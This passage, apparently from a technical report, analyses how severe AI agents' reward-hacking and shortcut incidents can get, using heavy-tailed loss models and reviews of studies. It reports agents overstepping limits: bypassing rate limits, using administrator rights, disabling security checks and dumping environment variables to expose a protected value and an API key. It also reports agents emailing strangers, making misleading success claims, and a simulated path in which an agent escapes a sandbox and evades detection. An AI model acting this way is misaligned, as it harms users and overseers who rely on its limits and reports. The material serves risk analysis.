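| Pareto, α = 3 | 22% | 5% | 1% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 46% | 22% | 10% |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 81% | 66% | 53% |
| Exponential | 33% | 6% | 0.8% |
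| Lognormal, average three times the median | 58% | 20% | 5% |
| Agent with three sizes of event | 99% | 91% | 90% |

The worst 1% of events account for slightly more of the expected harm under the exponential than under the Pareto with α = 3, although only the Pareto is heavy-tailed. With α = 3, about 96% of losses lie between 1 and 3, so most events are similar in severity. Harm is most concentrated in the bottom row, even though no loss there can exceed 100,000 units. Heavy-tailed severities therefore don't guarantee that a few events cause most of the expected harm. For Pareto losses, this happens only when α is close to 1.

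Pareto found that the richest 20% of Italians owned 80% of the property, and Nair and colleagues cite Microsoft's 2002 report that 20% of the bugs in Windows caused 80% of the errors. An exact 80–20 split corresponds to α of about 1.16. If the Pareto form holds for even the most severe events, the same split applies within the worst 20%, so the worst 4% of events account for 64% of the total and the worst 1% for about 53%. An 80–20 split in a firm's records is not evidence of this further concentration, because many distributions without a heavy tail produce the same split.

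When α is only slightly above 1, the true average is finite, but the average of an ordinary record tends to fall below it. With α = 1.1, the true average is 11, and the worst 0.1% of events account for 53% of the expected harm. A record of 1,000 events should contain about one event that severe, but more than a third of such records contain none, and their averages centre on about 5.

### When the average is infinite

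The derivation fails when α is 1 or less, because the average loss is then infinite. We can see why by grouping losses into bands of 1 to 10 hours, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on. Losses in each band are ten times larger and 10^α times rarer than in the band below. If α = 1.5, each band adds about a third as much to the average as the band below it, and the sum converges to 3 hours. If α = 1, every band adds the same 2.3 hours, so the sum over infinitely many bands is infinite. If α = 0.5, each band adds about three times as much as the one below.

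Any actual record still has a finite average, but that average tends to rise as the record grows. With α = 0.5, the typical total of n losses grows roughly in proportion to n², so a run with ten times as many events typically does about a hundred times as much harm. In this case the largest event keeps a large share of the harm however many events there are. For a long record, the total averages about 1/(1 − α) times the largest loss, or twice that loss when α = 0.5.

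When the mean severity E[X] is infinite, the usual formula for expected harm, λT · E[X], gives infinity for every run with a positive event rate λ, so it can't show that one agent is safer than another or that halving the number of events reduces harm.

### Real losses have a limit

The average loss can't be infinite in practice, because an agent can't destroy more than it can reach, and a company can't lose more than it has and owes. By Foss and colleagues' definition, a loss with any upper limit is not heavy-tailed.

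Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, explain why the average is still hard to estimate when losses are bounded. They consider losses with a very high severity cap, H. The data usually stop well below H, and up to that point the bounded distribution looks just like an unbounded one. An analyst who fits a Pareto tail may therefore estimate an α below 1 and conclude that the average is infinite. The true average is finite, but it depends mostly on losses between the largest one observed and H.

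To correct for this, they stretch the scale near H so that a loss approaching H becomes a number approaching infinity. They fit a heavy-tailed model to the stretched data, then reverse the transformation and calculate the average on the original scale. They call this average the *shadow mean* because it isn't directly visible in the data.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, applied the method to 565 armed conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 casualties. The raw data appeared to have an infinite mean, which would make human extinction only a matter of time. With H set to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion, they found a shadow mean at least 1.5 times the sample mean. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the same method to pandemics and notes that no model can distinguish a tail with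 a remote limit from one with no limit.

The war data have a counting problem that also affects gaming events. Historians combine decades of separate campaigns under names such as the Mongol invasions, which creates very large events that may never have been single events. Cirillo and Taleb considered splitting anything longer than 25 years but thought any cut-off would be arbitrary. They report that their estimate of the tail barely changed when they treated casualty figures as uncertain ranges and resampled the conflicts. An estimate from a small set of agent incidents would probably be less robust, because joining or splitting one chain of consequences could change the largest loss in the set.

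The size of the population fixes H for wars, but whoever sets up an agent's work partly chooses H by deciding which files the agent can change, which accounts it can spend from and which actions it can't undo.

The choice matters enormously when α is small. Take Pareto losses with a minimum of 1 and α = 0.5, and exclude everything above H, rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The average is then

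(√H − 1) / (1 − 1/√H) = √H.

Lowering the cap H from a million to ten thousand cuts the average severity from 1,000 to 100, so expected harm falls tenfold. With α = 2, the average is 2H/(H + 1), which is just under 2 for both caps and changes by only about 0.01%.

Another way to apply a cap is to count any loss above H as exactly H. This seems more realistic for agents than excluding large losses, since an agent that wipes out everything it can reach has done the maximum damage. For α = 0.5 the average is then 2√H − 1, or 1,999 and 199 for the two caps. Taleb and Cirillo's smooth transformation gives about 1,770 and 176. The averages from the three methods differ by up to a factor of two, but the lower cap reduces all of them about tenfold.

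This also makes expected harm hard to estimate from records when α is below 1. With α = 0.5 and a cap H of one million, a record of 100 events has only about a 10% chance of containing a loss that reaches the cap. An analyst who set H too low by a factor of 100 would underestimate expected harm by a factor of ten, and would seldom discover the mistake from the records. A list of what the agent can reach is better evidence about H than past losses are.

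### Preventing events or limiting severity

Halving the event rate halves expected harm for any severity distribution if prevention removes trivial and severe events in equal proportion. Lowering the cap on severity can reduce expected harm by much more than that or by almost nothing. The table shows average severity for Pareto losses when any event that would have exceeded the cap has a severity equal to the cap.

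| Tail index α | Average, cap of 1,000,000 | Average, cap of 10,000 | Reduction | Cap that would match halving the event rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,999 | 199 | 90% | 250,000 |
| 0.8 | 75 | 28 | 63% | 40,000 |
| 1.0 | 14.8 | 10.2 | 31% | 610 |
| 1.1 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 17% | 50 |
| 1.5 | 2.998 | 2.980 | 0.6% | 1.8 |
| 2.0 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0.005% | 1 |

Lowering the cap from a million to ten thousand reduces expected harm more than halving the event rate does when α is below about 0.89. At α = 0.5, lowering the cap only to 250,000 would match halving the rate. At α = 1.5, the cap would have to fall to 1.8, just above the smallest loss, to do the same, so preventing events is a much better choice.

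The same comparison applies to severities that don't follow a Pareto distribution. The average severity equals the area under the curve P(X > x), and a cap at H removes the area to the right of H. Lowering the cap reduces expected harm more than halving the event rate does whenever more than half of the area lies beyond the new cap. For the agent with three sizes of event, a cap of 10,000 units reduces expected weekly harm from 388 to 73, while halving the rate of all events reduces it to 194. Limiting severity is more effective here even without a heavy tail, because severe events account for so much of the expected harm.

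A team may also want a lower cap when it barely affects the average, because it makes very bad runs less likely. Suppose an agent is expected to cause 100 events with α = 1.5. Lowering the cap from a million hours to ten thousand leaves expected harm at about 300 hours but cuts its standard deviation from about 630 hours to 200. Halving the event rate instead would cut expected harm to 150 hours but leave a standard deviation of about 450. A large company might prefer fewer events, while a small one that could not survive a loss of 100,000 hours might prefer the lower cap.

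Preventive checks rarely reduce all kinds of events equally, and a check that catches only trivial ones may barely lower expected harm. A check aimed at the worst actions can lower it more than halving every kind of event would, but the team has to know in advance which actions those are. Capping the loss per event takes less foresight. For example, a backup that the agent can't touch limits the loss whichever command deletes the data. But someone still has to identify the losses that can't be reversed, such as a leak of customer records, which a backup can't undo.

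An agent with tighter limits on its access may finish less work, or may get stuck more often and take more shortcuts. At α = 0.5, lowering the cap from a million to ten thousand would reduce expected harm unless the event rate rose about tenfold. At α = 1.5, a 1% rise in the event rate would more than cancel the benefit.

The cap also has to cover everything that one event can affect. Taleb and Cirillo give the example of reinsurers, who limit the claim on each contract but may hold many contracts on the same risk, so their combined loss can be far larger than any one limit. Similarly, a firm might limit each of its 100 agents to 10,000 hours of damage. If one agent finds a way into a shared system and passes it to the other 99, that is a single gaming event, and its severity cap is 1,000,000 hours.

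## Models of how a small shortcut becomes a large loss

Two shortcuts that look identical when an agent takes them can cause losses that differ a thousandfold. If an agent deletes 3,000 records to clear an error, the loss might be an hour of work if a backup exists and someone notices the same morning, or months of work if there is no backup and nobody looks until the end of the quarter. Two simple models describe how such differences arise. In one, several factors multiply the loss, which tends to give a lognormal distribution of severity. In the other, the damage grows until someone finds it, which gives a Pareto distribution.

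### Several factors that multiply the loss

Suppose every gaming event starts as one hour of damage, and six circumstances can make it worse: the agent had access to a lot of data, there was no backup, other systems had already read the data, the damage reached customers, the cause was hard to trace, and nobody noticed for days. Each circumstance has an even chance of applying, independently of the others, and multiplies the loss by 4 when it does. The median loss is then 64 hours, the average is 244 and the largest possible is 4,096. On average, 7 events in 64 involve five or six of the circumstances, but they account for 66% of the expected harm.

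A product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution, because its logarithm is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and a sum of many independent terms tends towards a bell curve. Mitzenmacher's *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* connects this argument with the economist Gibrat's "law of proportionate effect" and notes that biologists use it to model organisms whose size changes by a random percentage at each step.

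The lognormal approximation works for ordinary losses but not for extreme ones. A lognormal with the same median and spread as the example gives a 0.7% chance of a loss above 4,096 hours, which is the largest loss possible in the example. The assumption that the six circumstances are independent matters even more. If they always occurred together, half of the events would cause a loss of 1 hour and half a loss of 4,096. The average would be about 2,050 hours instead of 244, although each circumstance would be as common as before.

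### Damage that grows until someone finds it

Suppose an agent invents a number in a table on the first day of a long run. Later steps use the table, colleagues use the output of those steps, and each wrong result leads to more wrong results at a steady pace. The damage then grows in proportion to its current size, so a loss that starts at x₀ reaches x₀ · exp(gt) after time t, where g is the growth rate. Suppose also that the chance of discovery in the next hour never changes. If d is the discovery rate, the detection delay averages 1/d. The loss exceeds x only if nobody finds the problem before time ln(x/x₀)/g, and the chance of that is

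P(X > x) = exp(−d · ln(x/x₀)/g) = (x/x₀)^(−d/g).

This is a Pareto distribution with tail index α = d/g. Reed and Hughes (2003), in *Power-Law Distributions from Exponential Processes*, use this argument to explain why a few genera contain very many species and a few gene families contain very many genes. *Thresholded Power Law Size Distributions of Instabilities in Astrophysics* (2015) applies a similar argument to physical instabilities that grow exponentially and stop at a random time.

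If damage doubles every 12 hours and takes 24 hours on average to find, α is about 0.72, and the average loss would be infinite if growth could continue forever. With an average delay of 6 hours, α is about 2.9 and the average loss is only 1.5 times the initial one. Under unlimited growth, the average loss becomes infinite once the average delay reaches about 17 hours (the doubling time divided by 0.69), where α = 1. These rates are invented, but they show that a fairly modest change in monitoring can turn a very heavy tail into a mild one.

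Real runs end, and the review at hand-back may stop the growth. For an event at the start of a run of length T, the average severity has two parts. Events that someone finds during the run contribute the integral of d · exp(−dt) · exp(gt) from 0 to T, and events that nobody finds contribute exp((g − d)T). In multiples of the initial loss, these add up to

(g · exp((g − d)T) − d) / (g − d).

The table uses this formula with damage that doubles every 12 hours.

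| Average detection delay, hours | Tail index α | Average severity, one-day run | Average severity, seven-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 24 | 0.72 | 2.7 | 51 |
| 48 | 0.36 | 3.2 | 773 |

Making discovery take eight times as long only about doubles the average severity in a one-day run, but multiplies it by about 500 in a seven-day run. With an average discovery delay of 24 hours, the median severity in the seven-day run is just 2.6 times the initial loss. About 1 event in 1,100 stays hidden all week and reaches 16,384 times the initial loss, and these events account for 29% of the average severity. Short tests would therefore reveal little about severity in long runs, even if they recorded every event correctly.

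Halving the initial loss halves every severity but leaves α unchanged. Multiplying severity by any independent factor with an upper limit also leaves α unchanged, so the two models can both apply. A backup or a smaller dataset then shrinks all the losses, while the relative rates of growth and discovery still determine how fast the tail thins out.

Damage can also grow by random percentages rather than smoothly, in which case its size at a fixed moment is roughly lognormal. *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven by Markov multiplicative processes* (2017) explains that if the moment is instead random and exponentially distributed, the size has a power-law tail. Damage would therefore look lognormal if people always measured it at hand-back, and Pareto if they found it by chance.

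### When damage would not grow this way

Many shortcuts do a fixed amount of damage. A skipped test in a module that nobody uses takes as much work to repair next month as today. Other shortcuts cause a steady loss per hour, for example when an agent raises the limit on a payment check and a few wrong payments go through each day. The severity of these shortcuts is proportional to the detection delay. If the chance of discovery is the same every hour, severity follows an exponential distribution, which has a light tail.

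Losses can also grow exponentially only while there is something left to damage. One corrupted record that doubles every 12 hours becomes about a million in ten days, and many databases are no larger than that. For a 30-day run with a 24-hour detection delay, the formula gives an average severity of about 390,000 times the initial loss, or nearly 200 years of one person's work if the initial loss is one hour. The damage would reach the severity cap long before it grew that large.

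Repair can stop the growth too. Reed and Hughes analyse populations with both births and deaths. The tail index is the stopping rate divided by the difference between the birth and death rates, and if deaths keep pace with births, the power law disappears. For agents, rebuilding every table from the original data each night might have this effect, as long as the agent didn't alter that data.

The assumption about discovery is just as important. Suppose damage doubles every 12 hours, and a firm reviews everything every 48 hours and never misses a problem. Problems that start at random moments would still take 24 hours on average to find, but no loss could exceed 16 times the initial one, and the average would be 5.4 times instead of 51. *Deformation of power law in the double Pareto distribution* (2024) studies this kind of change, from an exponentially distributed observation time to a uniform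 one. If reviews sometimes miss problems, the distribution of losses has a heavy tail again. With daily reviews, damage quadruples from one review to the next, so the average loss is finite only if each review catches more than three quarters of the remaining problems.

Large damage may also be easier to notice. If damage grows exponentially and the chance of discovery per hour is proportional to the damage so far, each additional unit of damage carries the same chance of discovery, and severity follows an exponential distribution. This probably describes an outage, which draws more complaints as it spreads, but not an invented result, since a hundred reports that repeat it look no more suspicious than one. Gaming events are more likely than ordinary mistakes to stay hard to notice as the damage grows, because the agent has already produced the signs of success that people check.

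### A simulation of an escape

Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, model how a shortcut during a test could become an attack on an outside organisation, as in the Hugging Face intrusion. Their simulated incident requires five stages in sequence: the agent takes a prohibited shortcut, escapes the test environment, obtains usable access such as a password, keeps that access long enough to act, and avoids detection until it has affected someone outside. The agent's capability affects the probability of the first four stages, and the strength of the controls affects the probability of the last four.

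They simulated 100,000 runs in each of four settings:

| Controls | Runs with an outside incident |
|---|---|
| Weak throughout | 2.50% |
| Strong network isolation only | 1.87% |
| Strong monitoring only | 1.09% |
| Strong at every layer | 0.30% |

The controls don't enter the equation in the paper's appendix for whether the agent takes a shortcut. With average inputs, that chance is about 36% in every setting, so a firm that measured only how often its agents took shortcuts would see no difference between the best setting and the worst. Layered controls make each of the four later stages less likely. With average inputs, they cut the chance that an event gets through all four from about 6% to 0.6%.

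Ozer and colleagues chose all the inputs by judgement, and they warn against reading the percentages as forecasts. They also repeated the simulation 300 times, changing every coefficient at random by up to 25%, and layered controls came out best and weak controls worst every time. This consistent ranking is limited support because it could only have changed by chance. Changes of that size can't reverse the sign of any coefficient, and the layered setting has stronger controls than the weak one at every layer. The size of the improvement, which ranged from 74% to 98%, is more informative.

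The simulation records only whether each run had an incident, so all 2,498 incidents in the weak setting count the same, whether an agent read one file or took over a company's servers. An 88% cut in incidents cuts expected harm by 88% only if the remaining incidents are no worse on average. Capability had the strongest link to incidents of any input, and incidents that get past strong controls may well involve the most capable agents. If those incidents were about eight times as severe, expected harm would not fall.

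The simulation also leaves out growth over time. It accounts for whether an agent kept its access "long enough" but not for how long, although in the growth model the loss depends largely on the length of the delay.

Severity estimates could come from other fields. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* bases its scale of losses on records such as public data on cyber losses and the software company GitLab's 2017 post-mortem. The paper does not treat any of these records as direct evidence of how often agents cause insurance claims.

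### Probability times severity times reach

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt they would then lose, and the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this to AI agents. Their formula for expected harm is

probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius,

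where the blast radius is how much the action can reach, such as the number of accounts or records. They work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, and they describe all their numbers as illustrative.

For the probability, they assume a chance h of harm at each of T steps, so the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − h)^T. They wrongly claim that when h is small, doubling T raises this probability "super-linearly", or more than doubles it. If the chance for the original run is P, the chance for a run twice as long is 1 − (1 − P)², or 2P − P², which is always less than 2P. With h = 0.001, the chance is 9.5% for 100 steps and 18.1% for 200. The curve is concave, almost straight while the chance is small and flatter as the chance approaches 1.

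The formula also undercounts harm in long runs because it uses the chance of at least one harmful action instead of the expected number. With h = 0.01 and 500 steps, it counts only about a fifth of the expected harm. Defining "severity" as the total harm from every event in the run avoids the undercount, but severity then depends on T, so the formula no longer fully separates the three factors.

Expected harm can still grow faster than linearly with the length of a run, because damage has longer to spread. Suppose gaming events occur at random times, at an average of 0.5 a day. Each starts with 1 unit of damage, which doubles every 12 hours until it is found, after 24 hours on average. A seven-day run then has an expected harm of about 56 units. Seven one-day runs have the same expected number of events but a total expected harm of about 6 units, if the review at the end of each day stops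 the growth.

Nagaraj and Lee split severity into the size of the harm and the share that people can recover. The recoverable share is the chance of detecting the action in time multiplied by the chance of repairing the damage after detection. If these are 80% and 50%, people recover 40% of the harm on average. When an action is irreversible, the chance of repair is zero, so if the whole loss occurs at once, as when an agent sends a payment that nobody can recall, detection has no value and only prevention helps. But detection can stop a loss that is still growing. If an agent leaks customer records every hour, discovering the leak won't bring back the leaked records, but it will protect the others.

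The three factors may also rise together. Nagaraj and Lee use the banking term *wrong-way risk* for cases where one cause makes harmful actions more likely, recovery less likely and the blast radius larger. Their main example is an outside attacker who manipulates the agent, hides the evidence and obtains wider permissions. In their worked example, the true expected loss is 2.1 times the product of the separate averages. Gaming events can have the same problem without an attacker, as in the earlier example of routine and delicate runs.

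### Does severity rise with capability?

Two theoretical papers from March 2026 argue that reward hacking does more harm as agents become more capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that judges its actions only by their outcomes, using an approximation of what its designer wants. A weak agent does little harm because it can't achieve much, but a highly capable one finds the outcome that scores best on the approximation, which is probably bad in ways the approximation missed. In the paper's example, a coding agent for an electricity grid is scored on keeping outages low. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

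Their theorem gives the minimum information about the designer's preferences that the objective must contain to avoid catastrophe, defined as an average result below a chosen safety threshold. It relies on strong premises:

- The designer fixes the objective in advance and never corrects it.
- The agent knows its environment and finds the best possible plan.
- The value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other.

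The last premise is the hardest to accept, since anyone who knows that deleting one customer database is bad can infer that deleting another is too. A second theorem allows for groups of outcomes that share the same value, but still assumes that one group's value can't be inferred from another's. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that companies usually deploy models with fixed parameters, which don't explicitly optimise any objective while they work. They leave open the question of when such systems are safe.

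The designer may also need less information than they suggest. They imagine millions or billions of outcome descriptions, each taking terabytes. But their bound depends on the information needed to pick out any safe outcome, which is usually much less than a full description of a particular one. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on their scale, where the best outcome scores 1 and an arbitrary objective scores one in a million, and even a capable agent has only a one in a billion chance of being able to bring about a given outcome. The bound is then about 9 billion bits, or 1.1 gigabytes. Language models train on far more text than that, though only part of it contains information about what people want, and the true requirement could be well above the bound.

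Even if the premises hold, the theorem doesn't show that severity rises steadily with capability. Another of their results shows that an agent with suitably limited capability can do better than one that acts without any information. Performance could therefore improve for a long time before it collapses, and the theorem doesn't specify how capable an agent must be for the collapse to occur.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that divides limited effort among many aspects of quality, of which the evaluation measures only some. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured aspects. They then assume that at least a fixed share of all pairs of tools interact, that each interaction adds something to check, and that evaluation budgets grow more slowly than the number of pairs. Under these assumptions, the share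 of quality that the evaluation measures falls towards zero as agents get more tools, and they conclude that "hacking severity increases structurally and without bound".

Severity in their model means missing effort rather than loss. An untidy layout and an unchecked backup could both be unmeasured aspects with the same shortfall in effort, but only the unchecked backup could cause a company to lose its data.

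Wang and Huang's proof of this conclusion also has a gap. It relies on distortion rising as the evaluation covers less, but the earlier result of their own that they cite for this shows only that some distortion exists. Their model contains a counterexample. Suppose quality rises with the square root of effort, the user values every aspect equally, and the agent gives measured aspects three times the weight of unmeasured ones. Total quality then falls short of the best possible by 11% when the evaluation covers half of the aspects, 13% when it covers a quarter, and only 2% when it covers 1%. The shortfall shrinks because the model assumes that the agent follows the user's real priorities among the unmeasured aspects, which are nearly all of them when coverage is 1%.

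Wang and Huang also conjecture that, above some threshold of capability, an agent might start to make its work harder to evaluate. To test their argument about tools, they propose giving the same model more tools and seeing whether its work gets worse on aspects that the evaluation doesn't measure.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses appear to be rising, as people use AI for more consequential work. It warns that losses could become heavy-tailed if nobody works to control the extremes. But larger record losses don't show that the tail is getting heavier, because more events tend to produce a larger maximum even if the severity distribution stays the same. For a power-law tail with α = 1.5, ten times as many events typically raise the largest loss about 4.6 times.

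The growth model links capability to severity more directly. A faster agent whose output more people and systems use can spread a false result more quickly. If damage doubles every 6 hours instead of every 12, and discovery still takes 12 hours on average, α falls from 1.4 to 0.72. The average severity of an event at the start of a seven-day run then rises from about 3 times the initial loss to about 800 times. If discovery also becomes twice as fast, the average returns to about 3 times the initial loss.

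## Controlled experiments that grade severity or vary task length

In an experiment, researchers can give agents the same task hundreds of times and read every step, so they find shortcuts that would go unnoticed in ordinary use. A few experiments also grade how bad each event was, or compare short tasks with long ones.

### Agents that meet a harmless error

In experiments at Cornell University for *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents small tasks and made something go wrong in each. A user might ask for a one-line summary of a file before a meeting, but the file is missing or the agent has no permission to read it. The team used seven such errors and tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in four *harnesses*, the programs that connect a model to its tools.

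The paper calls any unsafe or harmful response to such an error an *accidental meltdown* if no attacker is involved. A language model sorted the agents' behaviour into 13 kinds, noted whether the agent had told the user, and rated the severity of each case as low, medium or high.

Of the 1,920 runs with an error, 1,244 (64.8%) had at least one medium- or high-severity behaviour, and the affected runs had 2.04 on average. Agents disclosed only about half of these behaviours in their final answers. The user would have to find the rest some other way, which probably delays detection.

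All 1,920 runs contained a deliberately introduced error, so the 64.8% measures how agents react to errors, not how often they misbehave in ordinary work. If one ordinary task in 20 contained a similar error, and agents behaved well in the other 19, they would misbehave in about 3% of tasks.

The figure also depends on which errors the researchers used most. In 840 of the runs, the error was a web address that returned "404 not found". The 912 runs with GPT-5 at its default settings show how much the choice matters, because Jha and colleagues publish their counts for each error:

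| Error | Runs | Medium- or high-severity behaviours | Behaviours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected file that needs administrator rights | 72 | 210 | 2.9 |
| Permission denied | 72 | 151 | 2.1 |
| Website limits the number of requests | 72 | 141 | 2.0 |
| Local file missing | 72 | 132 | 1.8 |
| Web address returns 404 | 480 | 464 | 0.97 |
| Script needs software that doesn't exist | 72 | 6 | 0.08 |
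| Web page lacks the requested details | 72 | 4 | 0.06 |

The rate differs about fiftyfold between the top and bottom rows. Chance alone would move the 64.8% by only about two points in either direction, but a different mix of errors could move it much more.

### Which of the behaviours are gaming

An event counts as gaming only if the task appears to have succeeded, and many meltdowns end with no such appearance. In one run, an agent couldn't download a dataset because the website limited its requests. It searched archives, tried to get round the limit through another service, found the site owner's CV, and emailed the owner to ask for the file. It then reported that it had failed to get the data, so this was not gaming. It was still overreach, and the harm is real if the email goes to a stranger.

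Jha and colleagues group their 13 behaviours into five types. These are the totals for the same GPT-5 runs:

| Type | Typical behaviour | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope overreach | Searching unrelated files or websites | 341 | 31% |
| Boundary subversion | Using administrator rights, switching off a security check | 314 | 28% |
| Unauthorised outreach | Emailing strangers for access | 192 | 17% |
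| Unauthorised access and disclosure | Revealing a protected value | 151 | 14% |
| Misleading reporting | Claiming a result without evidence | 110 | 10% |

Misleading reporting is the type closest to gaming. In one example, an agent requested a missing data file, received a web search page instead, read the page's code into a table and presented an analysis of it. It is hard to say whether that was gaming or carelessness. The type also covers unfounded claims that a file doesn't exist, which don't make a task look finished.

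Some of the other behaviours count as gaming because they produce the answer. A user asked an agent running GPT-5.4 for one value in a protected file, but the agent was refused access. It searched the system's logs and then listed all the environment variables, which are settings that programs share. One of them happened to contain the value, and another contained the researchers' OpenAI access key. The agent returned the value in one line, as the user had asked. Jha and colleagues describe this run as specification gaming.

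The 10% therefore includes some claims that aren't gaming and leaves out runs like the last one. To get an exact count of gaming, someone would have to check whether the task looked finished at the end of each affected run.

Gaming and overreach also differ in how long they take. Errors made runs two to three times longer overall, and runs with a meltdown were significantly longer than runs with an error but no meltdown. Jha and colleagues suggest stopping an agent when it exceeds a normal number of steps for its task. But Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, was an exception. With the 404 error it made 80 false or unsupported claims in 120 runs, and its runs with a meltdown took 94% fewer steps on average than runs without any error. A step limit would interrupt an agent searching a stranger's website, but it would miss one that quits at once and makes something up.

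### What a medium or high rating covers

Every count in the study combines medium and high severity, so readers can't tell how many of the 1,244 runs had a high-severity behaviour. The rating rules give some idea of which behaviours the counts include.

Four of the 13 behaviours can never be rated low: bypassing a website's limits, trying to use administrator rights, weakening the security of a connection, and disclosing private content. They account for 330 of the 1,108 behaviours in the GPT-5 runs. An agent that skips the certificate check when it downloads a public text file therefore counts in the headline figure, even if the download fails.

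The high rating also covers a wide range, from sending one unsolicited request for access to revealing a secret or doing irreversible damage. In an earlier pass, the researchers used a scale from 0 to 5 that separated "serious" harm from "severe, irreversible, or broad-impact harm". The final rating has a single level for both.

The rules also allow a medium rating for an action that had no effect because the agent only planned it or the system blocked it. Between 45% and 70% of the behaviours that GPT-5 planned succeeded, depending on the harness. The ratings seem reasonably consistent, since the language model agreed with human experts on 89% of severity ratings in a check of 260 behaviours.

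The larger problem for estimating severity is that a rating describes what the agent did, while the loss depends on what happened next. In one run, GPT-5.2 got a 404 error when looking for a text file on a researcher's website. It then found the researcher's public GitHub account and read every text file there. One file contained an AI safety test with requests for help making a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account the agent was using, and the matter reached the university's administration and campus security.

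GPT-5 agents searched the web in a similar way 150 times in the 480 runs with the same error, apparently without such a result. Ratings would put all of these runs at about the same level, whereas a record of losses would show one run with a large loss among many with small ones.

### More capable models overreach more

Five of the 13 behaviours became more common with each newer model from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and also from the smallest version of GPT-5.4 to the largest. All five are forms of overreach or boundary subversion:

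- searching local files
- searching the web for hidden copies
- reading local files outside the task
- getting round a website's limits
- weakening a connection's security

If the order of the six models were random, a given behaviour would fit both patterns about once in 72 times, so about 0.2 of the 13 behaviours would fit by chance. Five is far more than that, although the behaviours aren't independent. For example, an agent that searches more websites also meets more limits to get round. Jha and colleagues are cautious about the trend because they had relatively few runs for each model other than GPT-5.

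The trend is in how often the behaviours occur and doesn't show that each one does more harm. The five behaviours don't include false claims, so the study is better evidence that capable agents go further when something blocks them than that they game their tasks more. More reasoning effort didn't help GPT-5, which had meltdowns at every level and tended to get round limits and use administrator rights more often at higher levels.

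### Risk as a rate times a weight

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) combines frequency and severity in one number. The Princeton team tested 15 models on two benchmarks. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers, such as a refund or a change of flight. GAIA contains general questions that require web searches, files and calculations. The team ran each task up to five times, and a language model checked the record of each run for violations of a list of rules.

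Each violation has a weight of 0.25 if it is low in severity, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. Only the worst violation in a task counts. The safety score is then

safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[weight | violation],

where the first factor is the share of tasks with a violation and the second is the average weight in those tasks. Rabanser and colleagues credit this approach to Kaplan and Garrick, who in fact argued against reducing risk to a product.

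The project's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, reports safety scores from 0.77 to 1.00 across the two benchmarks. It has a page for each model on the airline tasks, such as *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The table also uses the pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. The pages for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-5.2 (xhigh), which reasons for longer, come from an earlier edition.

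| Model | Tasks with a violation | Average weight of a violation | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.1% | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.4% | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 7.7% | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 33% | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64% | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The share of tasks with a violation varies more than twelvefold between these models, but the average weight varies by only a fifth, so the safety ranking depends almost entirely on how often violations occur. The same is true of the 13 models in Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, where the share ranges from 1% to 33% and the average weight only from 0.50 to 0.75.

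The averages for the best models are based on very few violations. The team dropped 24 airline tasks that contained errors, leaving 26. Over five runs of each task, GPT-5.5 had at most about eight violations. If the judge had rated one of them high instead of medium, the average weight would have risen by about 0.06, more than the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2.

There are even fewer cases on GAIA. In Princeton's *Safety on GAIA*, at least 95% of tasks had no violation for any of the 12 models. Six models have an average weight of exactly 0.50, which is what a single medium violation would give.

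An average weight also doesn't show how many violations were severe. GPT-5.5's average of 0.60 could come from 20% high-severity violations and the rest medium, or from 47% high and the rest low. Rabanser and colleagues chart the number of violations at each level and report that high-severity ones are rare.

Few of these violations are likely to be gaming. The most common kind was a wrong charge or refund, which is usually a mistake. In another kind, a customer talks the agent into breaking the airline's policy.

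### Why a bounded scale can't reveal a heavy tail

With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the worst possible event counts as much as four minor ones. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averages can hide disasters. They give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. Under their formula, that agent has a safety score of 0.99, the same score as an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of its tasks and never does anything worse.

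The problem is larger for the agent with three sizes of event, which cost 1, 100 and 100,000 hours. Suppose a judge rates these events low, medium and high. Their average weight is

0.9 × 0.25 + 0.099 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.2755.

Severe events contribute 0.001 of this, or 0.4%, although they cause 90% of the expected harm. A team that used the weights to choose between two improvements would choose the wrong one:

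| Improvement | Fall in expected harm | Fall in weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate every 1-hour event | 0.8% | 82% |
| Halve the number of 100,000-hour events | 45% | 0.2% |

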